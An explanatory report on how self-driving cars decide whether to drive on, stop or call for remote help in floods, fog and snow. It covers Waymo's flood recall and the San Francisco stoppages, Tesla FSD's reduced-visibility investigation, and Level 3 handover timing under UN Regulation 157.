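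Some engineers would object to weighing safety against delay. Ferreira and Fallahi treat safety as a fixed requirement when designing a car's hardware, so no saving can make up for a shortfall in safety. Under the same rule, a car would reject any route where the chance of impassable water exceeded a set maximum, however long the detour. A fixed maximum stops a company from justifying a dangerous shortcut by exaggerating how much a delay matters. It works less well when both options are dangerous, because a strict limit on one hazard can push the car into the other.

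Waymo reported a failure of that kind in another setting in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The company said its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because the software could fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

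### Unpublished rules and learned software

Companies do not publish the rules their cars use to decide whether to take a road in bad weather. The thresholds above are therefore a way to think about the choice, and nobody outside a company can check whether its cars use them.

There may be no water depth limit to publish, because some driving software learns its behaviour from many examples of driving, and its reaction to water depends on millions of internal values. If most of the water in those examples was shallow, and the human drivers slowed down and went through, the software could do the same in a flood.

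Engineers can estimate how deep water must be before a learned planner refuses to drive through it by testing the planner in simulated scenes with increasingly deep water. The depth might vary with the light, the traffic or the width of the road, so one series of tests is not enough. A company can also add a separate rule that overrides the planner whenever the estimated chance of impassable water exceeds a set threshold. Staff can inspect and change this threshold, but the rule is only as reliable as the estimate.

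### San Antonio, 20 April 2026

The clearest public example of a failed choice comes from San Antonio, Texas, where a flood swept away an empty Waymo car. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in the city on 4 April, about two weeks earlier.

Waymo described the later incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that was "potentially untraversable", slowed down and kept driving. The flood carried the car away, but nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026).

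The sensing worked at least well enough to detect the hazard, but the decision that followed was wrong. Waymo defined the defect as a decision problem too, saying that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a lane that may be impassable. A better camera or lidar alone would not have fixed that.

Slowing down would have made sense to get a closer look at the water. But the car drove on into water that turned out to be impassable, so either the software wrongly classified the water as passable after the closer look, or it never used the new data to revisit its decision. The filing gives neither the cause nor the distance at which the car detected the water. That distance would show whether the car still had room to stop.

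Waymo did not explain why the defect affects only higher-speed roads. The software may have given more weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic, as in the rear-end example. If so, that weighting was hard to justify once the car had slowed down, because slowing had already exposed it to some of the risk of being hit from behind.

### Recall 26E026 and its interim remedy

Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems, nearly the whole fleet, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

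Waymo's interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) calls this an interim software update, but nothing in the filing indicates that Waymo changed how a car responds once it has detected water.

A final remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May. Its letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to submit an amended report describing the remedy. No amended report appears to have been public by early December 2026.

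Under the interim remedy, staff and maps are supposed to keep cars away from flooded roads, so that a car no longer has to make the right choice when it reaches one. This was a sensible emergency measure because Waymo could apply it to every car within hours, whereas new driving software needs testing. But it works only if somebody expects the flood. A month later, a Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta before any official alert, and Quartz reports that it stood there for about an hour. The recall covers only higher-speed roads, and the Atlanta street may not have been one, but the same weakness applies to any road that floods without warning.

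A fleet rule also closes roads that turn out to be dry. Suppose 20 robotaxis use a road every hour. The road is under water for 2 hours a year, but the weather is threatening enough to close it for 200. The fleet rule would force 4,000 trips a year to take a detour, compared with about 40 if the cars could reliably refuse the flooded road themselves. At five minutes each, the detours would take about 333 hours a year instead of just over 3.

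Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026) reported in May that the cars were driving again but without customers. It was Waymo's longest shutdown up to then, according to a press report quoted in the blog post *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes* on Off the Kuff. The same report predicted little effect on passengers elsewhere except in severe weather. Severe weather soon led to the wider pauses of late May. Waymo also withdrew from the freeways that month, partly to give itself time to improve its software for flooded roads, according to S&P Global's *Waymo pauses US freeway robo-taxis to update software*.

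### The opposite error in San Francisco

During the storm of 18 November 2026, water spouting from manholes flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water instead of driving through it, which blocked one of the few lanes that were still passable. Infobae adds that this lane had the least water. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that another Waymo stood disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard.

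Waymo may have made its cars more cautious after San Antonio, but two incidents on different kinds of road aren't enough to show that. The car on Oak Street may also have ignored useful evidence. Water is less likely to be impassable if other cars have driven through it safely. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the water is impassable, and that impassable water would stop nine cars in ten. After one similar car gets through, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent, below the 0.2 percent threshold in the invented example. The evidence is weaker if the other vehicle is a tall lorry, and it soon goes out of date if the water is rising.

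A car that correctly refuses to drive through floodwater can still block the street if it decides too late. It could have turned off at the previous junction, but once it reaches the water with traffic behind it, it can do little except wait.

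## Stopping safely and calling for remote help

When a self-driving car can't continue in bad weather, a Level 3 system can alert the person in the car to take over. A driverless car has to find a place to stop, sometimes with advice from a remote assistant.

### Ranking the places to stop

*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), a short industry paper by the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, contains an early published ranking of just two kinds of stop. A car that can still steer, brake and detect objects well enough should leave the driving lane and park. Otherwise, it should make a controlled stop in its own lane, which the paper calls "stop-in-path".

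If we split the first category into three kinds of place and add the current lane, we get four options, ordered from most to least desirable in good weather.

| Place | Advantage | How bad weather can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Staff can clean and check the car | The drive there may be long and lead through the same storm |
| Parking space | The passenger can get out away from traffic | It may be flooded or full of snow |
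| Road shoulder | It is usually close | Water drains towards it, ploughs push snow onto it, and snow can hide its edge |
| Current lane | The car can stop there without changing lanes | Drivers behind may not see the car, and it blocks the road |

During the Atlanta storm of May 2026, Rachael Knudsen's Waymo tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). A customer service agent had to reverse it out. To stop safely in a storm, a car needs to know whether a car park is flooded as well as where it is on the map.

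Fog makes stopping in the lane much more dangerous, especially on fast roads. A driver who approaches at 100 km/h on a slippery wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 140 metres to stop. If the driver can see only 60 metres ahead, they hit a stationary car at roughly 90 km/h. At 50 km/h, they need only 45 metres and stop in time.

If the car in front keeps moving at 50 km/h instead of stopping, a driver approaching at 100 km/h only has to slow to 50 km/h. The gap shrinks by about 45 metres before the driver matches its speed, which is less than the 60 metres the driver can see. A car on a foggy motorway may therefore be safer driving slowly to the next exit than stopping, provided its sensors still reach far enough for that speed.

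The safer choice also depends on how long the car would be stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that a car stopped in a live lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of being hit by traffic, and a car driving on in the storm has a 1 in 2,000 chance per minute of crashing. A 20-minute stop then carries a 0.2 percent risk, while driving two minutes to a dry car park carries a 0.1 percent risk, even though each minute of driving is five times as dangerous. Stopping in the lane would be safer if the stop lasted less than 10 minutes.

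The car can rarely predict how long it will have to wait. Knudsen's car got stuck three times, and at one point a notification showed an estimated wait of 54 minutes for roadside support. An Uber with a human driver eventually picked her up, after about 20 minutes.

### When the lane is the only choice

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium says a car may have to stop in its lane in conditions such as a sudden white-out, extremely heavy rain or a flooded road. To reach the shoulder in a white-out, a car has to cross lanes its sensors can no longer check.

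The consortium therefore wants cars to be able to make a controlled stop at every point of a trip, including while trying to park, and to hold their position without electrical power. Ice makes holding position harder, because on a slope of more than 10 percent with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car slides even with its wheels locked.

The paper does not specify when a car should give up on parking and stop where it is. Stopping too early blocks a lane unnecessarily, but continuing to look for a place to park may take the car into deeper water. The consortium asked standards developers to write criteria for this decision.

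Companies now describe the same preference in general terms. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, "such as pulling safely off the freeway", if nobody answered its call for help. The robotaxi company Motional, in its reply to the same Senate inquiry, describes a controlled stop "as appropriate for the roadway and surrounding conditions". Neither company explains what its vehicles do when the shoulder is flooded.

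### What remote assistants do and see

Motional's letter gives a fairly complete account of how a request for help works:

1. The car recognises a situation it can't resolve, stops safely, and sends a description of the scene with a proposed plan.
2. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage.
3. The driving system checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it can do so safely.
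4. If advice doesn't solve the problem, the car stays where it is, and Motional may send someone to it.

Motional's assistants can access the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing inside the cabin. Waymo's assistants also see camera feeds and sensor data, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

Remote help is seriously limited in bad weather. If rain covers the camera, the remote assistant also gets a blurred picture. Even a sharp picture doesn't show how deep brown water is or how well the tyres will grip. Remote advice is probably most useful when the car detects the scene well but can't interpret it, for example when a police officer has closed a road with an oddly parked van.

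Remote assistants don't watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took one minute and any of the 70 could answer it, each car could ask for help once every 43 minutes on average, which may be ample on an ordinary day.

Outsiders can't check how often remote assistants step in. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose this, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. Motional said that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

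### Advice the car may refuse

The companies all told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that its system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion if conditions call for it. This protects against advice based on an outdated view of the road. For example, if an assistant approves a lane change just before a cyclist moves into the gap, the car can detect the cyclist and wait.

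The protection is weaker when the assistant is wrong about what the car asked. If the software can't tell whether water is passable and the assistant wrongly says it is, the car has little basis for refusing. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a case of this kind from the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator. A Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

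A car can also be too ready to reject a remote assistant's recommendations. Smith suggested this as one possible reason for the jams during the San Francisco power cut. The assistants may have been able to reach the cars but had nothing to recommend that the cars would accept. A car would then stay in its lane even while connected to an assistant.

It would make sense to let a remote assistant tell a car to turn round at a flooded road, since a mistake would only mean a detour. One person's guess from a camera image probably shouldn't be enough to send the car into water, because a mistake there can wreck the car and endanger its passenger.

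### Remote driving and a lost connection

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the car from a distance. Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can take control and drive at up to 10 mph. Waymo says its assistants do not drive, though its US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

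Delay limits how fast someone can safely drive a car remotely. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car covers 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph and 5.4 metres at 40 mph. A remote driver could therefore move a stranded car out of a lane with some margin for error, but driving it across a city in a storm would be much riskier.

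The connection can also fail entirely. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain and needs a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the car is left without help in a place its driving system wasn't designed for. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

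Thick fog could create the same problem if the car calls for a remote driver because the fog exceeds its weather limit, then loses the connection and is left in fog it can't handle alone.

Braking in a straight line is the simplest response to a lost connection. Several of the paper's researchers had earlier simulated this strategy, varying how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted. They judged it unsafe on an urban road under their assumptions.

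A remotely driven car can cause a collision by braking too hard or too gently. For example, it might be travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, with another car 14 metres behind. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, the cars collide, because the driver behind would need a gap of about 21 metres. If it brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind can stop in time, but the remotely driven car travels 48 metres before it stops instead of 16. Without working sensors of its own, it could hit something in front.

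The paper concludes that remote driving should take place only where the car can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the remote driver's help, using a system built for that purpose. This rules out using remote driving to rescue a car from weather it can't handle. The restriction seems right, because a storm too severe for the sensors may also damage the mobile network.

### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

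The San Francisco power cut is the best-documented case of many driverless cars requesting help at once, though it was unrelated to weather. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that a substation fire cut off power to more than 130,000 customers, and that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area.

Waymo says its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person for confirmation before crossing. On the day of the outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

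When cars request help faster than assistants can answer, the wait grows quickly. In an invented example, a very large fleet sends 80 requests a minute, each request takes one minute to answer, and 60 assistants are on duty. They answer 60 requests a minute, so the number of waiting cars grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 10 minutes to reach an assistant.

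A smaller fleet would limit the queue, because waiting cars send no new requests. If the 80 requests a minute came from 800 cars, each sending one every 10 minutes, the queue would stop growing at 140 cars. Another 60 would be getting help, and the remaining 600 would send the 60 requests a minute that the staff could answer. The average wait would be only about two minutes, but at any moment 200 cars would be standing still while they waited or got help, perhaps in the middle of junctions.

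If assistants could answer each request in 45 seconds instead of 60, the same 60 people could handle all 80 requests a minute. But stopped cars can add to the number of requests by blocking other robotaxis, which then send their own. Smith saw robotaxis blocking one another in images of the jams. He argues that a company may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if its system treats every car as independent.

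The backlog may not have been the whole problem. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Most of the cars parked at the roadside, but people reported 63 that had stopped in intersections. Waymo's post doesn't mention a lost connection, and its account of a backlog implies that many requests got through. Both explanations could be true in different parts of the city.

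Hiring more remote assistants shortens the wait for help but doesn't help a car that has no signal. Being able to leave a junction and park without asking anyone would help a car in both cases. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have done this, and he blamed regulators for requiring a mobile connection.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce the number of requests for remote help in the next power cut, but it wouldn't help in a flood, when the cars would need help with different problems.

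The timing of the company's decisions also made the stops worse. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), which draws on Mayor Daniel Lurie's text messages, reports that at 4 p.m. Waymo was still saying its service was running. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie wrote to Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The company paused service at 6 p.m. and told cars to pull over or return to the depot. Mawakana later explained that pulling over "may be best at times" because of the congestion. The depot is normally the best place to stop, but it had become a poor choice for some cars because the streets leading to it were full.

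Police and firefighters helped clear the cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, testified that officers had to help at at least four intersections and that one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo. She complained that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance", according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo replied that responders had asked for the ability to move its cars and that it did not want this to become the default.

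### The flooded intersections of 18 November 2026

Eleven months later, Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco's streets again, this time because of water. Besides the car that blocked a passable lane on Oak Street, one stopped in a flooded crosswalk, and another stopped in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside, according to Engadget.

Amy Gutiérrez was riding in a self-driving car during a storm when it stopped at the flooded junction of Fell Street and Masonic Avenue, where other drivers honked at it. After half an hour of failed attempts, remote staff got the car into the right-hand lane, Infobae reports, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. It isn't clear whether they moved it directly or sent it a series of suggestions.

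Edward Frazer spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay. The car pulled over about 10 times when it came to flooded streets, and he could no longer reach support, according to Barmann. Frazer guessed that too many people were calling at once. That would match what happened during the power cut, but passenger support may not use the same staff as remote assistance, and Waymo has published no figures for the day.

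Frazer's ten stops in a row suggest that the car was treating every flooded street as a new problem, though each stop may have been sensible by itself. The repeated stops were good evidence that the trip should end. A simple rule could have the car look for a dry place to let the passenger out after a set number of weather stops. Service also continued until about 11 a.m., so the fleet was taking new passengers into the same streets.

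It was reasonable for the Waymo cars to avoid some of the water. At about 10:35 a.m., the fire department rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater at Alemany and Bayshore boulevards, and the flooding reached about three feet in part of the Mission District. So human drivers misjudged the water too, with more serious results. The problem with the Waymo stops was mostly where the cars stopped. A car can also avoid the water by turning into a side street before reaching it, which doesn't block a lane.

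### Whether a stop in a live lane should count

Smith has stops like these in mind when he calls for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition and suggests that a car that just waits in traffic for remote help may belong at Level 3. The person who helps is arguably completing the fallback, which a Level 4 car should do by itself. Without a minimum standard, a company could meet the definition with a car that only brakes, leaving other drivers and the emergency services to deal with the consequences.

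The Level 3 label doesn't quite fit, though, because a Level 3 car hands the driving over to a person, and Waymo's remote assistants don't drive. A car that waits in a traffic lane for their advice might better be described as a Level 4 system that has failed to work as it should.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium argues instead that regulators and engineers must sometimes accept a stop in the lane as a valid minimal risk condition. If a car has a broken axle or faces a flooded road, and there is no usable shoulder, it may have nowhere better to go. A rule that never accepted such a stop could lead a car to cross a lane blindly in a white-out to comply. The rule would also be hard for any car to meet, since some roads have no shoulder.

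The two positions partly overlap. Smith objects to a pause that a human driver would not make, which would still allow a stop in a white-out, and the consortium asked for criteria on when a car may stop in its lane. They disagree about how to treat such stops until someone writes those criteria, because the consortium would let the stop count and Smith would not give a company the benefit of the doubt.

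Under SAE International's terms, a stop in the lane can be a minimal risk condition if the driving system still works and stops the car itself. If wet snow has disabled all the system's sensors and a backup stops the car, the stop is instead called a "failure mitigation strategy", although a driver approaching from behind in fog faces the same danger either way.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* offers a way to avoid the argument over labels by distinguishing a minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which the remaining risk is acceptable. A car stopped in a foggy motorway lane could then be in a minimal risk condition but not a safe state, and its maker would still have to show that the risk to others was tolerable.

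Smith's comparison with human drivers is easier to apply, but the result depends on which drivers are used. The car that stopped on Oak Street would probably fail his test because its lane was still passable. At a deeper flood a few miles away, a careful driver would also have stopped in the road, and two less careful drivers had to wait for the fire department.

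## Whether the decision is left to a human driver

When a robotaxi stops at a flooded street, its passenger can only wait or get out. At lower levels of automation, a person in the car makes more of the decisions.

| Type of vehicle | Who decides to start | Who decides to continue | Who decides to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (Level 2) | The driver | The driver; the system may warn, limit speed or switch off | The driver |
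| Level 3 | The driver, but the system switches on only within its limits | The system, until it hands over to the fallback user | The fallback user after taking over; the system if nobody responds |
| Driverless (Level 4) | The company, once a passenger has asked for a ride | The system, unless the company calls the car in | The system or the company; the passenger can ask to end the ride |

A Level 3 system's weather limit applies only to automated driving. If snow keeps the system from switching on, the driver can still drive through the snow manually, and nothing in the car checks whether that is wise.

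### What Tesla tells its drivers about weather

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name. It steers and controls speed on city streets and motorways, and detects the road ahead using only cameras.

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, part of the Model S manual, requires a fully attentive driver who is ready to act at all times. It warns that rain, snow, direct sun and fog can "significantly degrade performance", but gives no rainfall rate or visibility at which the driver should stop using the system. The driver therefore has to judge both the weather and how well the software is working in it.

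Tesla is stricter about its simpler features. Its *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, from the Model Y manual for Japan, tells drivers not to use cruise control on icy or slippery roads, or when heavy rain, snow or fog makes a steady speed inappropriate. Cruise control doesn't adapt its speed to road conditions, so a car set to 100 km/h on dry asphalt holds that speed when it rains. If the rain lowers the friction coefficient from 0.7 to 0.4, the braking distance grows from 56 to 98 metres.

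The car does make some decisions itself. If something blocks or blinds a camera, the car displays a message and may make the self-driving features unavailable. An undated article in Torque News describes Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, limiting its speed because of poor visibility. The on-screen message in the article's photograph showed a maximum of 75 mph. At that speed, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 194 metres to stop on a slippery wet road, so the limit would do little to protect anyone in thick fog.

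Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a group of early users in November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather and better avoidance of deep standing water but gives no test results for either. The notes also describe "decreasing strictness" in how the car monitors the driver's attention in its faster driving modes. This change seems odd while regulators are investigating whether drivers are ready to take over.

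### The investigation of crashes in reduced visibility

NHTSA opened that investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y with FSD switched on hit and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and one allegedly caused an injury.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last investigative stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. The estimated number of vehicles rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The agency was also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still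 hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis in October.

The alleged defect is in what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, the software that should warn the driver when the cameras' view becomes too poor. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

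Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA closed the first stage, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles doesn't give a crash rate. The 3.2 million covers every Tesla in the United States that has ever had FSD switched on, including cars whose owners no longer use it. The count of nine is probably too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data that kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly. To calculate a rate, NHTSA would need to know how far these cars drove on FSD in fog, dust and glare. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, the agency asks for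 monthly mileage in each driving mode. That would help, but it wouldn't separate foggy miles from clear ones.

The same letter largely excludes ordinary rain from the case. It defines reduced visibility as conditions the car can't clear for itself, and notes that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. Slippery roads are not part of the alleged defect either. A finding in Tesla's favour would therefore provide little evidence about using FSD in a downpour, and none about using it on ice.

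### Whether the driver should have known

The obvious defence of Tesla is that drivers can see fog and brake for themselves, Tesla's manual includes a warning about it, and drivers have agreed to supervise. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car at a closed freeway in California in October 2026, the state's highway patrol made the same general point, that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, though nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was on.

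The defence depends on drivers knowing how the fog they see affects the cameras. FSD may steer smoothly through haze because nearby lane markings are still clear, even though it can no longer detect a stopped lorry 100 metres ahead. The driver may notice nothing wrong until the car fails to brake. The effect of low sun is even harder to judge, because the driver can lower a visor and see well enough while a camera at another angle is blinded. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

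Tesla's public statements help explain that confusion. NHTSA's letter lists a company post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It also lists a reply by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed him would have had little reason to take over in fog. The agency asks Tesla whether each claim is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

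The letter also mentions that in 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla might have had a decent reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. But a driver who is watching the road, as the manual requires, may not notice a silent yellow message on a screen. NHTSA has asked for the studies behind the decision. It has also asked what Tesla did to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether that caused the system to miss more real hazards.

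The agency is also interested in hardware. Tesla used radar alongside cameras before moving to a camera-only approach from 2021, and one of the internal documents it gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA calls the document particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras and wants everything connected with it. The title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Radar works well in fog but is poor at recognising pedestrians.

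Tesla has said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Better processing could plausibly recover detail from an overexposed image, but it should help less in dense fog, where much of the light from a distant object never reaches the camera.

NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot and concluded that, in certain circumstances, the system's controls and warnings were insufficient for driver assistance that needs constant human supervision. Tesla recalled every car equipped with Autopilot, and the agency then opened another inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

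### How early a warning has to come

NHTSA's complaint about late alerts can be made more exact. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, the driver takes a time $t_r$ to react to the warning, and the car then brakes at a rate $a$. To stop in time, the driver needs the warning at least

$$t_w = t_r + \frac{v}{2a}$$

before the car would reach the obstacle at its original speed. The table uses 100 km/h and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, with the same illustrative friction coefficients as before.

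| Road | Latest useful warning before impact |
|---|---|
| Dry asphalt (0.7) | 3.5 seconds |
| Slippery wet road (0.4) | 5.0 seconds |
| Ice (0.1) | 15.7 seconds |

If the warning comes 2 seconds before impact on the slippery wet road, the driver can brake for only about the last 14 metres and hits the obstacle at about 93 km/h, which is 7 km/h slower than without the warning.

A reaction time of 1.5 seconds also applies only to a driver who is already watching the road. If a driver has been looking at a phone and needs 4 seconds to react, every figure in the table rises by 2.5 seconds. The driver is still just as responsible, but it is no longer realistic to expect them to prevent the crash.

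### Weather limits at Level 3

Level 3 is supposed to remove this problem by letting the person look away, but only within the system's weather limit.

Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system called Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, at first for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 95 km/h. It needed daylight and clear weather, and a moisture sensor in the wheel arch helped it detect a wet road. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 for its 7 Series, which also drove at up to 60 km/h. BMW's system could work in the dark, but it also needed suitable weather.

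Neither option did well. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the S-Class it updated in January 2026, and BMW reportedly dropped its system from the revised 7 Series.

Cautious limits like these are safe but make the system hard to sell. Suppose a commuter spends 30 percent of their motorway time in traffic slow enough for the system, 60 percent of that time is in daylight, and the weather is good enough for 80 percent of those daylight hours. The commuter could then use the system for about 14 percent of their motorway driving, and much less in winter. They would have to do the rest themselves, including nearly all the driving in difficult weather.

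### The handover under UN Regulation 157

United Nations Regulation 157 sets the rules for automated lane keeping on motorways in Europe, Japan and other places that apply it, but not in the United States. The UN's June 2026 regulation covers automated driving more generally, but Regulation 157 has a more specific timetable for handing control back to the driver.

1. Before it switches on, the system checks that the driver is belted in and available, that the road is suitable and that the conditions, including the weather, allow it to operate.
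2. While it drives, it continues to check that the driver could respond, using signs such as eye and head movements. If the signs stop, it warns the driver, and if they don't return within 15 seconds it requests a handover.
3. If it detects that it must give up control, it issues a "transition demand". The regulation names inclement weather as an example of an unplanned event, for which the request must come as soon as the system detects the problem.
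4. The system continues driving after the request. It may slow down, and it has to make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds.
5. The driver takes hold of the wheel and switches the system off, for example by steering.
6. If the driver does nothing, the system begins to bring the car to a stop, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure it can begin at once.
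7. When the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the car doesn't move again until the driver acts.

The system must normally wait at least 10 seconds for the driver to take over. People often describe this as the time the driver has, but the regulation can't guarantee that the fog, ice or stopped traffic is still 10 seconds away.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Further distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Total |
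|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

If a car travelling at 95 km/h detects a bank of fog 150 metres ahead, it reaches the fog 5.7 seconds later, when the driver may still be putting down a phone. If nobody responds, the car drives 200 metres into the fog before it stops, usually in its own lane. A Level 3 system therefore needs some ability to drive in weather beyond its limit, much as a Level 4 car does.

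Slowing down during the request greatly shortens the distance the car needs. If the car decelerates at a gentle 1.5 metres per second squared for the full 10 seconds, it is down to 41 km/h by the end and needs only about 205 metres in total. The driver also takes over a slower car. The regulation permits this slowing but doesn't require it in every case, although the system is expected to adapt its speed to poor visibility.

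### Experiments on taking over

Researchers usually study handovers in driving simulators, and their results may not carry over to the road. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control on a simulated motorway when nothing dangerous was happening. Under Regulation 157, the car could already have been braking to a stop by the time the slowest of them took over.

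Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they are in control. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. At 95 km/h a car covers about a kilometre in that time.

In *Investigation of Older Driver's Takeover Performance in Highly Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018) tested how well 76 younger and older drivers took over in clear weather, rain, snow and fog, with about 20 seconds' warning. Bad weather made the takeovers worse, and the older drivers were slower to respond. The drivers had twice the regulation's minimum warning of 10 seconds, so 10 seconds may not be enough in fog.

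Reaction time alone can be misleading, because a driver who takes over quickly may do it badly. If a startled driver swerves 3.5 metres sideways in 2 seconds, even perfectly smooth steering needs a friction coefficient of about 0.56. Dry asphalt has enough grip for that, but a slippery wet road with a coefficient of 0.4 doesn't, so the car skids. A driver who took 4 seconds to make the same move would have kept control.

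### The worst moment to hand over

Many critics object to Level 3 because the system drives while driving is easy, then hands over control just as the road gets slippery or the view disappears. The person taking over has been doing something else. They have also had less practice, since they missed the easy driving that would have taught them how the car behaves that day.

The usual reply is that the car can ask the driver to take over much earlier if it knows about the weather ahead. Road-weather stations, forecasts and reports from other cars could warn it of fog 3 kilometres away, which would make the fog a planned event. At 95 km/h, that gives the driver nearly two minutes, enough to take over, steady the steering before reaching the fog and perhaps leave at the next exit.

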